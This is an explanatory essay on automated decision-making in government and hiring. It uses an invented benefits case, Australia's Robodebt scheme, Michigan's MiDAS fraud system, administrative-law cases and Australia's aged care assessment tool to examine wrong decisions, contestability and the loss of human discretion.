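# Automated decision-making and the loss of human choice as a present-day harm of AI

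## What automated decision-making is and why it is counted as a harm

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person. Governments use it to calculate benefits and taxes, and companies use it to screen job applicants and to grant or refuse credit. Some of this software learns from data, but much of it only does simple arithmetic. Critics count ADM among the harms AI does now, rather than those it may do later, for more than one reason.

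In an invented case, Ruth Adler lives on a disability benefit. One night, a program at the benefits agency checks her file against bank records, finds an unexplained deposit and gives her a fraud score of 71. The agency has set the program to stop payments for scores of 70 or higher, so it stops hers. The deposit was an insurance payout that the rules let her keep. The next morning, an official agrees with her on the phone, but he cannot restore her payment because his software has no option to restore payments the program has stopped.

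Ruth is the *decision subject*, the person about whom a decision is made. The 71 is a *risk score*, a number that a system assigns to a person to predict something, and the 70 is a *threshold*, the value at which a consequence follows. Since she was not cheating, she is a *false positive*. This was a *solely automated decision* because no person was meaningfully involved before it took effect. The law may well give somebody at the agency *discretion*, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the individual case, but the man on the telephone cannot use it. Ruth also has very little *contestability*, the practical ability to learn of a decision, dispute it and have it changed.

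### How much of the decision the software makes

People disagree about how much of the work software must do before it counts as automated decision-making (ADM). *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed public bodies in the Australian state of New South Wales, included systems that make the final decision, recommend one, guide an official through the steps or only gather some of the facts. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines ADM more narrowly. Its 2026 report on hiring, *Recruitment rewired*, applies the term only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The broad definition has the advantage of including systems whose owners wouldn't call them ADM. Public servants in New South Wales objected when the researchers used the term for their software. They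 preferred names like "workflow systems", and some thought "ADM" fitted only where a program had replaced a person.

Two kinds of system fall between a program that displays facts and one that decides alone. A quick way to classify a system is to ask what happens if the official does nothing.

| What the software does | In Ruth's case | If no official acts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Shows the odd deposit beside her file | Payment continues |
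| Recommends | Proposes stopping the payment and waits for approval | Payment continues |
| Decides subject to veto | Will stop the payment on Friday unless an official objects | Payment stops |
| Decides alone | Stops the payment overnight | Payment stops |

An influential engineering scale places approval and veto one step apart. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two. On their account, a process with a *human in the loop* produces no decision until the person has contributed, while a *human on the loop* monitors a process that runs by default and can intervene. Greyhound racing in New South Wales has something like the latter in eTrac, a system whose outputs the stewards can and do override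 on race days. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, apply "human in the loop" more loosely to any design that builds in human oversight at strategic points, so readers can learn little about the person's role from seeing the phrase in a policy document.

Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee much either. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as "in the loop" however routine it is, so an official who approves every case unread still qualifies. Two other terms set a higher standard. *Human oversight* means arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. *Meaningful human involvement* means review by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome, though how often reviewers actually change it has to be tested by experiment. The timing of a review also matters. An auditor who reads the agency's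 logs once a week may get the program fixed for later claimants, but this doesn't change the decision that left Ruth unpaid.

ADM does not require machine learning. A spreadsheet formula that sets a rate of payment is ADM if the payment follows from it. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a January 2026 report by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), quotes the Attorney-General's Department as saying that relatively simple rules-based systems deliver most of the federal government's ADM. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found simple automation and data matching more widespread than AI. They thought problems typically come from how an agency uses a system, not from the technology inside it. One of their examples is the state's fully automated birth registration, which matched parents' entries against hospital data.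 The law forbids offensive names, but the designers had not foreseen that a parent might enter one, and a journalist was able to register her baby as "Methamphetamine Rules". Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with equally simple methods. It used averaged income to pursue welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, and a Royal Commission found that it did not comply with social security law.

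### Five complaints

Someone who objects to what happened to Ruth may be making any of these complaints:

1. The decision is wrong. Ruth was not cheating.
2. The decision is unfair between groups. Perhaps people with casual work have more irregular deposits, so that honest casual workers lose their benefits more often than honest people with salaries.
3. Nobody can explain the decision or change it.
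4. Nobody is answerable for it. The agency blames its contractor, and the contractor blames the bank's data.
5. A person was denied a human judgement, or a choice, and this would be so even if the outcome had been right.

Wrong decisions and officials' inability to correct them tend to occur together, so people often confuse the two problems, but they need different remedies. Better bank data would reduce the number of wrong decisions, but the official would still be unable to correct those that remained. A "restore" button would let the official correct them, though casual workers would still need it more than anyone else.

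The complaint about human judgement can be isolated by imagining that the program has no other faults. In this case, Ruth really had hidden income, the program errs rarely and equally rarely for every group, its letter sets out the reasons, anyone can have the facts rechecked, and a named director answers for the results. Someone who still objects must think that the agency owed Ruth a person's attention before it took away her income. That is a claim about how institutions may treat people, so error rates can neither prove nor refute it. Many readers will no longer see anything to object to, and the debate over a right to a human decision is about whether any objection remains. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, in *Minding the machine* (2000), found it arguable that simply being judged by a machine can insult a person's integrity and dignity, at least where the person had no reason to expect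 it or the institution had no good reason for doing it.

Australia's notorious Robodebt scheme is poor evidence that automated decisions harm people by removing human choice. It unlawfully calculated welfare debts from averaged income, and conscientious officials using the same averages would have wronged the same people.

Losing a choice is a separate issue. Ruth never agreed to be given a fraud score and had no other way to get her benefit. A man who lets an AI assistant pick his insurance has agreed to it, but some years later he may find that he no longer makes such choices himself.

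The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that merges earlier classifications of AI risks, has a single entry, "loss of human agency and autonomy", for people delegating key decisions to AI systems and for AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. The possible results range from feeling disempowered to becoming "cognitively enfeebled". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database's current page, has separate entries for discrimination, unreliable performance and lack of transparency, the last of which also covers the difficulty of holding anyone accountable.

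*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found loss of agency in 33% of its source documents, compared with 63% for unfair discrimination. Loss of agency made up 3% of the 1,612 risks catalogued. These figures count mentions by people who write about AI risk and do not measure how often the harm occurs or how bad it is. The label is also applied loosely. IBM's *Impact on human agency risk for AI* (2025) describes a threat to people's ability to make choices and act in their own interests, but explains it in terms of false and manipulative content, which has little to do with Ruth's case.

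### Legal history since 1978

Legislators sought to protect human judgement long before they worried about biased training data. France's data protection act of January 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that appraised human conduct on automatic processing that described a citizen's profile or personality. Government and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their sole basis. The next section of the act gave people a right to know and dispute the data and logic used against them, an early form of contestability.

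In the 1960s and 1970s, computer scientists built early expert systems such as MYCIN and DENDRAL to capture specialists' knowledge in formal rules. Wagner and colleagues recall that these designers regarded human intervention as inefficient or inconsistent.

Few countries copied the French rule until the European Community did so in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave every person a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied when the decision had legal or other significant effects and the processing evaluated personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. Bygrave quotes the European Commission's reasons from the drafting process. In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect a person's interest in "participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him", and feared that institutions would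 base decisions on a "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it also worried that human decision-makers might give too much weight to a computer's output because it has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". Psychologists now call this *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

The Commission's 1992 commentary also suggested how banks could use automatic credit scores. A bank could lend on the basis of a score alone, but if the score was negative, it should protect the applicant, for instance by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

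Bygrave admired the principle but doubted the drafting. He compared the right to a house of cards because it applied only if several ambiguous conditions all held. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 kept the right in Article 22. In a later chapter, *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017), Bygrave judged the new version stronger on its face but still doubted its practical effect. France kept its special rule for courts. Forteza's *Amendement no CL104* (2018) restated it for the GDPR era, and a committee of the National Assembly adopted the text. In Britain, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for firms to take decisions without human involvement, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

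### How widely institutions use it

Nobody has a reliable count, because nearly every figure depends on institutions describing themselves.

New South Wales has come closest. Weatherall and colleagues contacted 206 state departments and agencies. Of the 77 that replied, 46 reported using or planning ADM, and they listed 136 systems. Fourteen local councils listed another 77. About a third of all the systems were still in planning, development or trial. The most common type at state level guided officials through a decision but left the decision to them, though the researchers warned that moving to full automation would take only a small change. A later list from the state's ombudsman included more than 275 tools in use or planned, a number that iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* called conservative.

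At the federal level, the OAIC found 64 statutes that authorise computers to make decisions, across 23 agencies. In October 2025 it searched those agencies' websites as a member of the public might. Four agencies disclosed that they used ADM in decisions, and none had published a policy on it. The others may use ADM without disclosing it, or may not use it at all, since a statute can authorise automation that an agency never adopts.

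British figures need similar care. Central government departments must now publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in dealing with the public. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, and a later page, *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (OECD), counted 125. Most of that growth probably reflects the duty to publish. In finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reported that 55% of firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that only 2% were fully autonomous. These are shares of uses, not decisions, and a single use can process many applications. A survey of AI also excludes fixed-rule systems.

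Another reason to distrust the 2% is that an organisation can automate a decision without noticing, and surveys that ask organisations to classify themselves will miss those cases. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) reports that most believed their tools merely supported decisions, while in practice the tools were making them without meaningful human involvement. The ICO itself, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, says a little more cautiously that "many" employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings are weak evidence of how common this is among all British employers.

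### Why institutions automate

Speed and cost are the obvious reasons to automate decisions. An employer with thousands of applications for a few posts cannot read them all carefully, and the ICO accepts that automation can help candidates as well as firms by handling large volumes quickly and consistently. Sometimes the public wants it too, as in New South Wales, where demand for online birth registration exceeded what the pilot provided.

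Consistency is the more principled reason. Bygrave's 2017 chapter cites the legal theorist Denis Galligan for the idea that fair treatment partly means applying criteria generally and consistently. People are bad at this. Two officials with the same file can reach different answers, and interviewers have favourites and sometimes prejudices. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) notes that automated tools may help reduce the human bias in traditional hiring. A program applies the same rule to everybody, which is an improvement if the rule is sound, but any mistake in the rule affects every file.

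The fair comparison is therefore between the program and the officials Ruth's agency could hire, working at their real speed. If they take ten weeks to review each new claim carefully, claimants go ten weeks without money, including those the program would have paid correctly on the first day.

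## How a record becomes a decision about a person

To stop someone's benefit or recover a debt, an agency has to match records, calculate a figure from them, decide what to do about it, notify the person, and withhold or collect the money. Officials used to do most of this work, and they could notice a mistake at each step. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed them from nearly all of these steps.

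Robodebt ran under several official names from 2015 to November 2019. It is unusually well documented because of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of the commission's report, which explains how officials checked incomes before the scheme and what the scheme changed.

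### Matching the records

Australian welfare recipients report what they earn each fortnight, because the law ties their benefit to that fortnight's income. Employers report wages to the tax office, often as a single total for the financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two sets of records for years, but its officers treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year they read the roughly 20,000 files that looked worst and contacted the recipients. If a mismatch remained unexplained, they required the employer to supply detailed pay records before deciding whether to raise a debt.

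Robodebt started from 866,857 mismatches over three financial years. The department now treated an employer's figure as sufficient grounds for a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. A mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, as the Royal Commission pointed out, but the planners seem to have inferred hundreds of thousands of debts from the number of mismatches. Officers had also probably already recovered most of the money for those years, since they had started with the worst files.

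Matching also introduced errors. When the software failed to match an employer's name correctly, it could count the same wages twice. Employers could also report a job that had lasted a few weeks as lasting the whole financial year. An officer who read the file and made phone calls had a fair chance of catching either mistake. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission saw "a serious question" about whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed the data to the department.

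### Turning the records into a figure

The program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period under review and treated the result as the person's income for each one. Officers had previously used this method, called *income averaging*, in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their real pay. It does no harm to someone on a steady wage, but it misstates the fortnightly income of people who move in and out of work, as many welfare recipients do.

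This simplified example uses an invented rule, under which a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on the benefit, earning nothing. She reports all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the program divides by 26.

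| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Reduction the program calculates | No benefit paid | A$425 |

Her averaged income exceeds A$150 by A$850, and the A$425 is half of that excess. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$5,525, though she owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,077.50.

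Suppose a man actually earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it during the 13 fortnights when he claimed benefit. He would owe exactly A$5,525, and his annual earnings would be the same as hers. Even a careful programmer could not have told the two apart using that total, but their payslips would have immediately shown when each of them earned the money.

The departments had reason to expect many people like her. Carney (2026) notes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that data the departments already held contradicted the assumption of steady incomes. They also knew of the legal problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not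 mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

### From a figure to a debt

The threshold was the amount a recipient could earn in a fortnight before losing any benefit, A$150 in the example. If the averaged income was higher, the department presumed an overpayment and raised a debt.

Robodebt required recipients to prove that they did not owe a debt, whereas previously an officer had to find evidence that they did. Sometimes they needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some recipients were embarrassed to let a former boss know that they had been on welfare.

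Robodebt therefore worked like a system whose decisions take effect unless someone vetoes them, except that the veto belonged to the person the decision was about. If she did nothing, the program averaged her income and the debt followed. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

The department could lawfully charge the 10% penalty only if the person had failed to report a change in income. An average cannot prove that, so the penalty needed separate evidence. The Commission found no sign that anyone had considered the question.

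### Telling the person

Officers used to contact recipients to ask whether there was a simple explanation for a mismatch. The new letters told people to go online, and the department left out the responsible team's phone number so that recipients would have no alternative. Its planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

Many letters never reached anyone, because the department sent them to the postal addresses and online accounts it had on file, and some of the people it was writing to had left the welfare system years before. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most people would end up with averaged incomes.

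Replying could be just as damaging. The website showed people their total earnings for the year and asked them to confirm the figure. Many did, because it was correct, but the site did not warn them that the program would then spread the total over fortnights when they had not worked. The eventual debt notices did not explain the calculation either, which made it very hard to find the mistake and dispute it.

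In September 2016, after a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

### Taking the money

The department deducted debts from the benefits of people still on welfare and required former recipients to agree to repayment plans. If they did not respond, it could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds. Many of them first heard of the debt when a collector called. Under the old process, an officer would have tried to speak to them before deciding that they owed anything.

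The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. People were involved in the process again, but only after the debt notices had gone out.

### How Robodebt ended

Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and kept pursuing the rest. In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the department to the Federal Court. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income over matching periods. The government then settled Amato's case. In November the court declared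 that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged income information that a debt existed.

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty as well as incompetence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

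Counts of the people affected vary. Carney gives 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, while an earlier estimate in *Accountability and justice* was about 433,000 people. Around 381,000 people had paid, and the government refunded them A$746 million. Some accounts list these refunds alongside A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts, but Carney treats the A$1.751 billion as everything the government had to repay or cancel, in which case adding the refunds would count them twice. Adding the two compensation settlements to the A$1.751 billion gives about A$2.4 billion, the total cost reported in The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

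The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* reports that the scheme instead cost the government A$565.2 million.

In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first compensation settlement of A$112 million. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50. After an appeal, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. The court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Legal and administrative costs could bring the total to A$548.5 million. People who chose an individual assessment of their losses should start receiving money in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

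Money cannot compensate for all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of young men who died by suicide after the department raised debts against them and they struggled to clear their names. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, the Commission was confident there had been other such deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and this evidence cannot show how many people would have lived without Robodebt. But it is strong evidence that the debts caused severe distress to people who were already struggling.

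### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan built a similar chain at about the same time, but its program led to findings of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to claimants in October 2013. The complaint in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, as described in a 2018 opinion by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how it worked. MiDAS averaged a claimant's income over the weeks of a quarter, even if she had truthfully reported weeks without pay. If this produced a mismatch, it sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, which might ask whether she had intentionally given false information. Certain answers, or no reply within ten days, automatically led to a finding of fraud. She then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount.

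Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot establish. An unanswered questionnaire is hardly better evidence, particularly since some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in how MiDAS imported data, which meant that the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

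The 93% in that headline comes from a state review of 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically (Associated Press, 2017). The state auditor's figure was similar. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the auditor's figure is weak evidence of how accurate the findings were overall.

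Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers a larger review of 62,784 fraud cases that people had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. In the other 22,589 cases, the computer had flagged possible fraud and passed the case to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%.

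Cases investigated by humans had a much lower error rate, though still a terrible one. Human investigation may not explain the whole gap, because the cases were not assigned at random and investigators may have received ones in which fraud was more likely to begin with. In most of the reversed cases, people had not meant to cheat but had received money they were not entitled to. These cases were false positives for fraud, but the agency could still have reclaimed the overpayment without the penalty.

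The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and required trained staff to review every suspected case. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches. The agency said that its computer errors had led to false fraud accusations against about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) explains that the US$20 million settlement in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which did not win final approval until January 2024, covered only about 3,000 of them. The agency had separately promised more than US$20.8 million in refunds after its own review.

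The *Cahoo* plaintiffs were less successful. In 2023, a federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The evidence showed that each of the four remaining plaintiffs had received a questionnaire, notices and at least 30 days to protest before the state took any money. The court held that no earlier case had clearly established that those forms were constitutionally inadequate, without deciding whether they were.

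### Was any of this AI?

Robodebt can seem a stretch as an example of AI harm because its central calculation was simple division. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who studied the system for the Royal Commission, found no AI in it. The New Daily's *Department withheld robodebt advice* (2023) quotes her as calling it "relatively basic" automation that could not learn over time. The appeals court likewise said MiDAS used logic trees, which are branching rules that people write by hand.

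This objection is right about the technology, so the two cases cannot show how often a modern trained model would wrongly accuse someone. A model with detailed payroll data might have learned to recognise people with irregular work and not flag them, but it might also have made mistakes that were harder to find. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) notes that algorithms built from data tend to behave less predictably than hand-written ones and to inherit biases from the data. The government defended Robodebt for years even though anyone who knew its formula could check it by hand.

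The later steps in the chain do not depend on how a program calculates its figure. If a sophisticated model had wrongly flagged the woman in the example, she would still have had to answer a letter sent to an old address and find payslips from years ago. An officer who phoned her could have learned that she had been out of work. When the department dropped that call from the process, it lost its best chance to catch the error before she had a debt.

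Keeping people in the process would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, and staff also raised debts from tax-office figures when recipients didn't respond. Carney's survey of the research includes Paul Henman's argument that the real causes of Robodebt included a public service too eager to please ministers, and that it was not a failure of technology.

Automation made the bad policy affordable on a national scale. Officers handling 20,000 files a year would have needed 43 years to get through the first 866,857 mismatches. They could have worked faster by skipping the enquiries to employers, but paying enough officers to handle the files would still have reduced the savings that had persuaded the government to adopt the scheme.

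## Who holds the power to decide in government

Robodebt was unlawful because averaged income could not prove a debt. An agency can also act unlawfully, even when its calculations are correct, by letting a program make a choice that Parliament gave to a person. Administrative law, which controls how officials use their powers, had rules about this long before computers. These rules are similar in Australia, Britain and other countries that inherited English common law.

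### What the law expects of an official

A statute usually gives a power to a particular office-holder, such as the secretary who heads a department. If the statute allows the secretary to stop a benefit, someone with the secretary's authority has to stop it. Ruth Adler's payment stopped overnight without anyone acting, so her agency would need another law that makes the program's output count as the secretary's act.

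The secretary cannot read a million files herself, so statutes let her delegate the power to decide to her staff. She may not delegate it without that permission, and she cannot simply appoint the software as a delegate, because ordinary delegation is to people. Her staff may use a program as they would use a calculator. But if they approve whatever it returns, the real choice may belong to whoever picked the threshold of 70, possibly a contractor with no legal power over anyone's benefits.

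An official with discretion must also not *fetter* it by applying a rule mechanically. The leading British case concerned grants for industrial equipment. The ministry refused to pay for any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords let the ministry keep its rule, provided that officials stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Ruth's program has no way to consider new arguments. If the law lets the agency choose whether to stop a payment, a program that stops every payment at 70 removes that choice.

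The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that between April 2022 and July 2024, Australian agencies' systems automatically cancelled job seekers' payments without the oversight that the law required. Parliament had amended the law, but the agencies had not made sure their systems complied with it. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

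Officials must also consider whatever the statute makes relevant. A program can use only the information its designers gave it a field for, and the one in Ruth's case had no field for insurance payouts. An agency can make up for this if its staff are prepared to examine the facts behind the output. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong*, which concerns one man's dealings with the immigration department over protection visas, urges agencies to check an automated result whenever there is a serious question about it.

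### Whether a computer can make a "decision"

All of these rules assume that there is a decision to examine. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an Australian court had to determine what counts as a decision.

Mr Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the office to waive the interest and agree to a payment arrangement. Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes* explains that an officer with the power to decide entered information into a computer-based template letter. The letter, dated 8 December 2014, said the office would accept a lump sum if he paid it by 30 January 2015. The tax office later maintained that it had never agreed to waive the interest.

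The court ruled for the tax office in May 2018 by two judges to one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) notes that even the majority thought a natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. The majority still held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. Under their test, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and the officer had never reached that conclusion.

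Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that the test describes what usually happens when an official decides something, but doubted that it suited automated systems, which can now make complex decisions without human thought. According to Sladen Legal's *Decisions, decisions, decisions*, he also objected that the majority's approach let the tax office treat one part of the letter, the payment arrangement, as binding and another, the waiver, as no decision at all. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October because it had too little prospect of success.

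In *Pintarich*, an officer used a template and the letter said more than he meant, so the case was not really about a machine deciding. But if there is no decision without thought, as the majority reasoned, a fully automated refusal may not be a decision either. Many statutes allow appeals only against "decisions", so the person refused might have to go to court just to make the agency decide her case properly. The majority's worry was fair, because a slip with a template should not necessarily cost the public A$335,000. But a power to correct mistakes promptly would deal with that without leaving everyone who gets an official letter to guess what its sender was thinking.

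Legislatures usually avoid the problem by *deeming*. A typical clause allows the secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats their output as the secretary's own decision. Australia's social security law has such a clause, and many of the 64 federal statutes that authorise computer decisions work similarly. Deeming helps the person affected as well as the agency, because it gives her a decision to appeal and an office-holder who must answer for it. It does not make the decision good or prove that the program took into account what the statute required.

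Some deeming laws also let a person replace the computer's decision. Under Australia's Migration Act, the minister can substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working correctly. This power does not help someone who received a bad decision from a program that worked as its designers intended. Thousands of families could make that complaint about aged care.

### The Integrated Assessment Tool

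Australia uses the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to assess older people who want government-funded help at home, and the result has been binding since November 2025. According to Aged Care Insite, an assessor interviews the person and records their mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances. Some answers come from a set of 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses as needed.

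The software then assesses first what the person can do for herself, then how well her existing help meets her needs, and finally any "compounding factors" that make her case more complicated than others with the same scores. The result is a funding level, a place in a programme for people with lighter needs, or a finding that she does not qualify. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. An error of one level can change her funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000. A second algorithm decides how urgently she needs the money, which matters because more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026.

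Under the Aged Care Act, a human official called an assessment delegate still formally sets the funding level, but she must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, show that the department reads those criteria as leaving only one lawful answer, the one the tool produces. In October 2025 the department prepared to tell assessment organisations that their staff must accept that answer.

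The software had an override button, which prompted the user for a reason. The department reserved it for cases such as end-of-life care, short-term restorative care and residential care. It planned to monitor the button's use and raise any improper overrides with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts. The aged care assessors had no legal power, even with the button, whereas Ruth's official had no such button but may well have had the legal power to help her.

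| Who | Could do | Could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Choose the answers and later amend them | Change the resulting level |
| Assessment delegate | Issue the decision, or request correction of an error within 42 days | Choose another level |
| Internal reviewer or tribunal | Order a new assessment and another run of the system | Set the level |

The bottom row is surprising because Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal normally makes the official's decision afresh. But it has only the powers that the official had, and here no official could pick a different level, so the tribunal could not either. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, made the point in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* that even after a successful appeal, a human does not make the final decision.

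Under pressure, the department began letting assessors reopen an assessment and change their answers. Experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a workaround. Assessors can now correct a wrong answer, but if every answer is true and the result is still wrong, they can change the result only by entering something false.

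The old doctrines against fettering discretion and ignoring relevant matters give surprisingly little protection here. On the department's reading, the delegate has no discretion to fetter, and she can hardly ignore a relevant matter if the Rules tell her exactly what counts. The power to weigh individual cases has gone to the people who wrote the Rules and the software, who decided how to weigh them before meeting anyone affected.

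The Act requires delegates to follow criteria, methods or procedures that the Rules prescribe. In an October 2025 email, a department official said that the Rules spell out the first two stages but not the regression equations, the statistical formulas behind the compounding factors. Someone who lost funding because of the third stage could argue that those equations are not law.

### How often the tool gets it wrong

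Nobody knows. There is a lot of evidence that it sometimes gives people too little, and almost none about how often.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that people whose health had worsened asked for reassessment and were given lower levels of support, and that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Insite reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers have direct experience of these clients, but they also earn more when clients have larger packages. The second algorithm has also drawn complaints. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* (2026) describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs who faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait.

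Aged Care Minister Sam Rae responded in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) that about half of one per cent of assessments go to review, and that assessors had completed more than 130,000 in a single quarter. The low review rate offers little reassurance, because people had only 28 days to request a review, often did not know how the tool had scored them, and could at best be reassessed using the same system.

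The way the tool was developed gives some reason for concern. In 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments over three months, and the consultants Taylor Fry reviewed whether the data was fit for building a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. They said it was prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect funding. Their review did not cover whether it would be good enough to replace the human decision-maker. They also found that assessors had made very little use of the cognition tests in the first half of the trial. Critics later worried that the tool underestimates cognitive needs, though the department had noticed the gap and reminded assessors partway through.

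The Hindustan Times article says there is no public sign that anyone has compared the funding people got with the care they turned out to need. The designers instead had experts use a person's answers to estimate how much support she would need. The article warns that the algorithm may systematically allocate less than experts would. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, felt "fury" at seeing it become a prescriptive algorithm.

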